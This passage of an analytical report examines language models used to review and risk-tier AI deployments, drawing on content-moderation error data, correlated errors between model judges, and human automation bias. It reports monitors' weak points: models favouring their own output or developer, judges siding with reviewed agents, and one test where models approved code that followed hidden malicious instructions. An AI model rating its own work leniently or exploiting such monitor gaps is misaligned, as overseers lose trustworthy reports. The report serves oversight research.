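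Training can discourage this habit. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) used 1,908 pairs in which the same image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it, so the image alone never determines the answer.

An organisation could easily run the deletion test on a reviewing model by removing the recruitment entry from the copy of Annex III in the prompt and checking whether the model still rates a CV-screening tool high-risk. If it does, the model may be relying on what it learned about the Act in training, which may predate the July 2026 amendment.

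A policy change also makes error figures from before and after it hard to compare. Meta loosened its rules on speech in January 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US while violating content remained about as rare as before in most areas. The exceptions, which Engadget covered in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, came as Facebook removed less content overall. A platform that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals, even if its judgement hasn't improved.

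### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has set a common template that requires figures for accuracy, precision and recall. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by language.

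*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The last column below shows the share of items that actually broke the rules, calculated from the other three columns on the assumption that all three describe the same set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking rules |
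|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its automated systems missed nearly half of the violating content. Taken literally, YouTube's figures for user content mean that in a million items, automation caught about 16 of 10,800 violations and was still 98.9% accurate, but YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. The regulation lets platforms choose their method as long as they describe it, so YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way for user content.

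TikTok's recall is much higher than Facebook's, but the two figures probably measure different things. TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploaded videos, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, so a set in which 96% of items break the rules can't be a random sample of uploads. It more likely consists of content that TikTok's systems, users or reviewers had already flagged, which would leave out violations nobody had noticed. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 90%.

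Precision also depends on what a company counts. Meta reported 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram under the DSA. Its own worldwide estimates for the third quarter of 2025, which include decisions by people, were just over 90% and 87%. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

A vendor of models that review AI deployments could publish equally flattering figures without stating anything false. A buyer should ask which files the vendor tested, how it chose them and how many were risky.

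### Appeals, and the posts that nobody reports

Platforms learn about some of their mistakes through appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves over two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. That figure can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Reversals are a much smaller share of all removals. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%.

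Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Only the other 2,907 are evidence of moderation quality, and in 59% of those the centre overturned the platform's decision. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up.

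Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases behind the 63% figure, and they chose which posts to dispute, so even that figure isn't an estimate of how often platforms wrongly leave posts up.

Reversals on appeal miss most of the more dangerous errors, in which a platform leaves a harmful post up. The author of a harmless post that was removed has a reason to appeal, but a decision to leave a harmful post up gets appealed only if someone notices the post, reports it and then contests the platform's refusal to act.

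Facebook's figures show that successful appeals could reveal only a small fraction of moderation mistakes. Out of 10,000 posts that break the rules, its automation would remove 5,200 and miss 4,800. It would also wrongly remove about 217 harmless posts. If a fifth of the people who posted those 217 appealed and won, there would be 43 recorded reversals, compared with about 5,000 mistakes. People would catch some of the 4,800 missed posts later, but not through appeals by those who posted them.

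Checking removed posts can't reveal the violating posts that a system missed. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). To learn what its systems miss, it also estimates prevalence, or how common violating content is on the platform. The DSA template includes a similar measure, such as the share of all views that go to violating content.

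Prevalence is also an imperfect measure, because it changes when the people labelling the samples label them differently. Meta attributed several increases in prevalence in late 2025 largely to better reviewer training. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said AI would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards. In that report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% to 0.07%. Some of the reduction could come from the change in measurement.

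### Differences between languages and groups

The breakdown by language is the least complete part of the DSA reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Appeals suggest that moderation can work poorly in smaller languages. digiQ, a Slovak digital safety group, disputed posts attacking Roma, migrants, LGBTQI+ people and religious minorities. Appeals Centre Europe reports that nearly all were in Slovak and had either passed through the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. The centre ruled against the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review, against 64% for a Polish group that mostly disputed posts in Polish. Because each group selected its own cases, the difference doesn't show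 that moderation is worse in Slovak than in Polish.

There is even less evidence on how moderation errors vary between demographic groups. Platforms have to describe this variation only "where possible", and the hate speech cases show which groups some missed posts attacked but not how often moderation fails each group.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages on general knowledge questions in a chat, not on moderation. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. An organisation that receives files in several languages should therefore test its reviewing model in each one. But 200 dangerous deployments spread evenly over the EU's 24 languages would give it only about eight per language, too few to measure recall.

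### How far the comparison holds

Deployment triage differs from content moderation most clearly in the number of cases. A good moderation classifier needs tens of thousands of labelled posts, but the whole US federal inventory for 2025 has 3,611 individual entries, and some of their labels are doubtful. Training a classifier on past deployments is therefore rarely possible, and using a model that applies a written policy is more realistic. A precedent library would also have far fewer cases than Xiaohongshu's. The rule that a case without a close precedent goes to a person is still useful, and it would apply far more often.

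A small caseload also has advantages. A platform has to remove some posts automatically because it has too many for people to read. An organisation with a few hundred proposed deployments a year can have a person make every refusal, and can have people read a much larger share of the files the model cleared.

The evidence also differs, because a moderation model judges the post itself, while a reviewing model usually judges a description written by someone who wants approval. People try to disguise violations in their posts, but a threat or a slur has to remain recognisable to its readers. Someone describing a tool can leave out the fact that makes it risky. Published error rates for moderation therefore can't be used as estimates for intake forms, and they are probably too low.

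Feedback on deployments is slower than in content moderation and harder to connect to the original decision. Platforms can learn of a wrongful removal within days, although independent appeals took 65 days on average. When Meta's false positives briefly more than doubled in late 2025, the company traced the increase to a bug. In an organisation that reviews five files a week, a similar bug could go unnoticed for months. If a CV tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that the tool existed or that a reviewing model had rated it low-risk.

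Most complaints would come from vendors contesting high-risk ratings, since low ratings would rarely be challenged. Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its technology, and an organisation might likewise train its reviewing model on successful appeals. If it used only those, the training data would include many needless flags but almost no wrongly cleared tools, and the model would gradually become more lenient.

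To correct for this, an organisation needs an equivalent of a prevalence estimate. It could pick cleared deployments at random some months after launch, then have reviewers check how staff use them, read the complaints and compare both with the original form. This takes far longer than relabelling a post, but reviewers can find a tool that has started ranking people since its review, which they would miss by rereading the file.

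## Errors that the reviewing model shares with the systems it reviews

A reviewing model and the system it reviews are often both language models. They may come from the same developer or even be the same model. Suppose Harrow Freight's CV tool treats a two-year gap in employment as a sign of unreliability, without accounting for parental leave. A reviewing model may judge the tool's ratings reasonable because it makes the same assumption. This is a shared error, a mistake that two systems make on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

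Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If an organisation has another model check the files that the first one cleared, the second may miss many of the same dangerous deployments.

### How many cases two reviewers both miss

Let m1 and m2 be the shares of dangerous deployments that two reviewing models miss. The share that both miss is

m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The first part is the share of cases both models would miss by chance. In the second part, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two models' misses, which is 0 if they miss cases independently. If each model misses 10% of cases, the first part is 1% and the square root in the second part is 9%. With a ρ of 0.5, both models miss the same 5.5% of cases (1% + 0.5 × 9%).

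| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both | Number, out of 200 dangerous deployments | First model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 6.5 | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 0% |

A less correlated reviewer isn't always better, because its own miss rate also matters. If the second model missed 25% of dangerous deployments but had a ρ of only 0.3, 6.4% would get past both models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for pairs of models that check whether claims are true. About half of the shared errors in its tests were chance overlap, so more accurate reviewers would have reduced shared errors, as would more independent ones.

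A second reviewing model also adds false alarms. Suppose a file goes to a person whenever either model flags it, and each model independently flags 5% of harmless files. In the earlier batch of 10,000 deployments, false alarms would rise from 490 to about 956.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This excludes the agreement that comes from both models being right. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

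Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. Exam writers include tempting wrong answers, so two people who both miss a question might also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Where the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake.

The rate of shared errors was higher for models from the same company, by about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller one. Accuracy could matter more than the developer. The regression for the smaller set implies that, when both were wrong, two models from different companies would choose the same answer 74% of the time if each was one standard deviation above average in accuracy, compared with 54% for two models from one company that were equally far below average. Even models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. A model from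 Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

The same study had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is close to what Harrow's tool does. The researchers compared some of these ratings with human ones and found that the models tended to differ from the humans in the same direction. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65.

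Errors that models share can cause harm across many deployments. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. A reviewing model that assesses hiring tools one at a time could miss this harm, because no single tool causes it.

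*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but its expected agreement is the level that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option in a third of that 4%. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a disagreement counts for less when those probabilities are close than when both models are confident.

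Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, current models make fewer errors and have a larger proportion of them in common, which would limit the benefit of better reviewers. If each reviewer's miss rate fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses (ρ) rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the share missed by both would fall only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

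Neither CAPA nor the 60% figure can be used as ρ in the joint-miss formula. If reviewers can only flag or clear a file, two that miss the same dangerous file have given the same answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a more suitable figure. Nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. If that correlation held for risk tiering and two reviewers each missed 10% of dangerous files, about 4.5% of dangerous files would get past both.

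Judges with different designs can also fail on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds judged material such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria. On 84 errors that Jev, one of the decision models, had made with high confidence, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors were independent, the rate would be about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with 48% if the errors were independent.

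Combining the two kinds of judge therefore improved accuracy little. In one arrangement, a decision model settled the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a cheap language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, though it often cut costs by more than half. Pooling all the judges' verdicts did not clearly improve accuracy either. An organisation that escalates only the cases a model is unsure about would get no second opinion on the model's confident errors, and the other models would have repeated most of them anyway.

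The human labels may account for part of this result. On material with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Some of these errors may have been defensible answers.

### Gaps in training data

A reviewing model can share errors with the system it reviews because both have the same gaps in their training data or read ambiguous instructions the same way. It may also prefer output similar to its own, or tend to adopt the viewpoint of the system under review. An organisation needs to know which cause applies, because a clearer rubric can correct a misread instruction but can't supply a fact that nobody realises is missing.

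Suppose the training data of both a reviewing model and a vendor's compliance assistant end before July 2026, so neither has learned that the amended Article 5 bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The assistant may write that such a system has only transparency duties, and the reviewing model may repeat the error. Including the current law in the prompt would fix this particular mistake.

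Models also learn opinions from the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that models consistently put the risk at about 10%, although people disagree considerably about it. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The paper concludes that the estimate is unlikely to be an independent judgement. Similarly, if an organisation asks five models how dangerous a type of deployment is, all five may repeat the same published opinion.

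A shared attitude to AI could also distort risk ratings. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary estimates by about 10%. But *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models stated more trust in human experts than in algorithms, and that this bias changed with the test method. We can't predict from either study whether a reviewing model would underrate or overrate the risk of an AI tool.

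Small errors in the same direction can add up. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared models' estimates with experts' for one ransomware scenario. The models' estimates of individual probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but the paper warns that the total risk calculated from the models' estimates may be systematically too low.

### Ambiguous instructions

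A model can have all the relevant facts and still misunderstand the question. Davvetas and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act doesn't clearly define the limited and minimal tiers used in their benchmark, so a scenario's keywords can determine which of the two it is placed in. Two models that respond to the same keywords will agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that the tier is right.

Missing information creates ambiguity as well. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports 14 disagreements between a model and human experts over the risk labels of 138 AI uses. In all 14, the experts found too little information to choose a label, while the model chose "low risk". The number of uses in each tier matches the numbers in the ExploreGen study of facial recognition, so these are probably the same labels. The result covers only one model, but it comes from actual risk tiering, and other models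 could easily make the same mistake if the rubric has no instructions for handling missing facts.

Unwritten conventions can cause several models to make the same error. In one set of learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, about 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels. Neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than about 4% there. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. A compliance team could also have unwritten conventions, such as treating every sorted list of applicants as a ranking. But the Decider read the same criteria and was nearly as accurate as the human raters, so missing conventions can't be the whole explanation.

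Models can agree with each other more than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' mistakes in maths tutoring. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus. An organisation that saw only the agreement between models would probably trust them too much.

If rewriting the instructions with a clearer definition removes the shared errors, ambiguity probably caused them. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt had almost no effect on the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Ambiguous wording was therefore unlikely to be the main cause in those tests, although the reworded prompts added no new definitions.

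### Preference for similar output

A judge that prefers its own writing may overlook faults in it. This self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be the best one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate judgements of their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even when authorship was hidden.

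Models differ in how much they favour their own output. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own output down. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

One proposed explanation for why judges favor answers from their own model family is that they favor familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this by recording the probability each judge assigns to the words of every answer, then checking how much these probabilities explain its preference for its own family.

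Shared gaps in knowledge can look like self-preference. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Overall, the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Shared errors could produce this pattern even if the judges had no preference for a familiar style, because a judge that has learned the same falsehood as another model will mark that model's answer correct.

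Kim and colleagues show that using a model to grade other models can inflate their scores even when the grader has no preference for their style. They used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Less accurate models got inflated scores because some of their wrong answers matched wrong answers in the key, and models from the same company as the one that supplied the key often gained the most.

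Because of self-preference, a vendor might get a better rating in a compliance review just by writing its documentation with the same language model that reviews it. In AIReg-Bench, some OpenAI models were too lenient and another was too harsh towards excerpts written by an OpenAI model, which suggests that sharing a developer doesn't by itself determine whether the reviewing model is lenient.

### Taking the side of the reviewed system

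A transcript usually contains an AI agent's reasons for its actions but no objections to them, so a reviewing model may adopt the agent's viewpoint. According to METR's statements quoted by Hall and Thompson, investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that the models helping them analyse transcripts often sided with the agents under review.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific version of this problem with ten models. A model wrote code or took an action, then rated how correct or risky it was, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The models often gave the same action a better rating in the original conversation. In one test, they were five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in its source files when they rated it in the original conversation than in a new one.

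The bias was stronger for bad work, which made it harder to tell from good work. In a new conversation, the model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one about 99% of the time, but in the original conversation this fell to between 89% and 92%. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably help.

Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended mainly on whether the action appeared as the model's own earlier output, and it was often weak or absent when another model had produced the action. A developer that tests a monitor only on stored examples may therefore overestimate how well it works.

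The bias is fairly easy to avoid. Harrow should submit each transcript for review in a new conversation, preferably to a different model, instead of asking its applicant assistant at the end of the chat whether it broke a rule. This prevents the model from treating the transcript as its own work, but the assistant's explanations can still sway a new reviewer.

### Whether a model under-rates deployments built on itself

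Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a reviewing model gives a lower risk tier to deployments built on itself. Hall and Thompson say they are only beginning to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that it is circular to have models estimate the risks of systems that share their architecture, but this warning is not based on a measurement.

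The closest evidence is mixed. Khullar and colleagues' result on stated authorship suggests that naming the underlying model in a file might make little difference. But when Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story concerned their own developer. There was no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

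*Value Leakage* (2026) used other questions about AI companies and got partly different results. Claude models again favoured Anthropic, but GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned against Google. *CAREBench* (2026) had frontier models judge child-safety failures, a task closer to a compliance review, and found no strong pattern of leniency towards models from their own families.

Researchers could test whether models give lower risk ratings to deployments built on themselves. They could take 100 intake forms with agreed risk tiers and make three copies of each, identical except for the name of the underlying model. Each of the three named models would then review all 300 copies. If the bias exists, each model would rate the copies bearing its own name as lower risk than the other two models did. A second test could use unlabelled transcripts from real deployments to check whether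 models also give lower risk ratings to output that resembles their own.

The broader evidence on shared errors also comes mostly from exam questions and grading. Errors could be less correlated in risk tiering if the prompt contains the relevant law, because the models would rely less on what they learned in training. They could be more correlated if forms leave out important facts, because every reviewer would lack the same information.

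### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to measure shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask a model about a claim and its opposite separately, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The proportion of claim pairs on which this happens sets a minimum for the rate of shared error.

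Suppose two models review 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these, both models also accept the true claim, so the check finds the error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent but wrong, and nobody can distinguish them from correct answers without knowing which claim is true.

In a test of 15 open-weight models, the check found between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes". On three of the four datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could establish only that at least 2% to 11% were. It finds even less when models answer consistently, because their remaining shared errors seldom involve contradictions.

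A compliance team could check a model's consistency by asking separately whether a tool ranks applicants and whether it leaves them unranked. The two options must be exact opposites, so "high-risk" and "minimal-risk" would not work, because a system could be in neither tier. If two models both misread "organises applications" as simple filing, each will consistently answer that the tool doesn't rank anyone, and the check won't detect the error.

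### Models from other developers

The strongest evidence for using another developer's model comes from tests in which one model checks another's answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* For each pairing of an answering model with a checking model, they compared the percentage of all answers that were correct with the percentage of accepted answers that were correct. If 60% of all answers were correct but 75% of the accepted ones were, the gain from checking was 15 percentage points.

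Models gained least from checking their own answers, and they usually gained more from checking answers from another model family than answers from their own. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers given by themselves or by models in their family. The models tested were open-weight and dated from 2025 or earlier. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most, so the gain could be smaller for legal judgements.

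Switching developers helps less when both models review the same material. Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers on language models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The shared-error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

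These results don't necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues' checking models assessed answers written by another model, while Gorbett and colleagues compared judgements of fixed claims. An organisation therefore has some reason to avoid reviewing a system with the same model that the system is built on, but less reason to expect that two reviewing models from different companies will make different mistakes. The organisation should use its intake form to ask which model a product uses, and the vendor should report any later change.

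Larger panels have the same limitation. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, but each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. The panel was about as accurate as its best member on one dataset (72.0% versus 71.8%) and less accurate on another (77.7% versus 84.2%). More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little.

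Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time on the first dataset, while independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Sending only split verdicts to a person would leave these errors uncorrected.

### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can compare two dates or check for a blank field without relying on a language model's assumptions. In the ComplianceAtlas test, rules combined with a model found more gaps than GPT-4o did alone, but the study didn't measure whether the rules caught errors that a second language model would have missed.

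Rules, like a decision tree, protect against shared errors only if the answers fed into them are correct. A safer rule would require a quotation to support every "no" and send the file to a person if one is missing. This would have caught uses like the 14 that a model rated low-risk for lack of information.

The rules in a rubric offer less protection when a language model applies them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective criteria, and concludes that changing the rubric isn't an effective way to control this bias.

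### Human samples

Organisations need human labels to learn how many dangerous deployments their models all miss. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and judged model against correct answers, because error rates vary between combinations.

Suppose an organisation has 100 files that people have confirmed are dangerous. One reviewing model misses 12 of them, a second misses 15, and both miss the same 7, so the second model catches only 5 of the first one's 12 misses. If the misses were independent, both models would miss about 2 of the same files. Here the correlation between their misses, ρ, is about 0.45. With so few files, the true share missed by both could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, but this rough estimate is still more useful than knowing that the models have different developers.

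A random sample of cleared files is still necessary, because known cases may not resemble the ones that models miss. The sample has to be even larger than with one reviewing model, because fewer dangerous files remain among those cleared. If both models cleared roughly 9,000 files in the batch of 10,000, including 14 of the 200 dangerous deployments, a random sample of 300 cleared files would contain fewer than one of those 14 on average.

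Reviewers can find more errors by reading the least certain verdicts first. Gorbett and colleagues found that 10% of all jointly accepted claims were false, compared with 23% of the tenth with the least certain scores. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that models often repeat each other's most confident errors, so people should also read some files that every model confidently cleared.

People may make more independent judgements than models do. Kohli estimates that human panels in the same tests were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the model panel. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answers counted as correct were the majority view of the same group of annotators. The estimate also assumes that annotators are interchangeable, but compliance officers who have trained together may share habits.

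Statistical corrections for a judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels an organisation needs, but Kohli cites a proof that they cannot reduce it by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. An organisation that needed 1,000 human labels to measure a system's error rate without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

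## What human reviewers catch after a model has sorted the cases

Meta has automated much of its content moderation and much of the risk review of its own products, and people do the rest. For years, Meta's staff assessed almost every new feature before launch, looking for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, 2025).

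### Which cases people at Meta still see

According to internal documents that NPR obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists risk areas and requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those where the team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

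Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", although the documents showed it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argues that AI isn't suited to the task at all.

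Meta disputed NPR's account. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the privacy association IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write rules in advance, software applies them, and any issue that the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. Even if people wrote every rule, a team that describes its project wrongly can get the wrong rules, and perhaps nobody will read closely enough to notice.

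In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most cases. Experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact cases.

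Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports that the company reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. When existing requirements don't cover a new kind of product, senior experts decide what to do, and Meta turns their decision into a requirement for later projects. This saves work, but one mistaken decision can then affect many products.

Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person assessed. Its public accounts don't give the size of these audits or the number of mistakes they find, so the best evidence on how well people catch a model's errors comes from experiments on other tasks.

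### Deference to a suggested answer

People who check a model's answer often adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt. In the main test, the majority of an unaided group chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. In groups that saw GPT-4's labels, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. The figure stayed within that range when the researchers told people that the suggestions came from AI.

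GPT-4's suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they had an extra question to answer.

Deference also distorts measurements of the model. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A compliance team would inflate its model's measured accuracy in the same way if it scored the model against tiers that officers chose after seeing the model's answer. Some of the labels the annotators adopted may have been reasonable, since the task was subjective, and trained officers might defer less than these crowdworkers did.

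Training doesn't fully protect people from a model's errors, however. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The trial had no group without advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

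Experience only partly protects reviewers from a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories, a task similar to assigning risk tiers. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested the categories. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

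People can also give a model's advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. The researchers concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI than to a person assisted by the AI.

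In an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially on decisions. Most of those experiments predate advice from language models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), newer reviews find that doctors assisted by language models outperform unassisted doctors on several measures, though results vary widely. Both findings can be true, because a person may do better with an accurate model than without it but still worse than the model alone.

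### Mistakes that reviewers notice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of error people catch. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of company emissions. The researchers planted errors modelled on ones language models had made in earlier work. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the task's written definitions.

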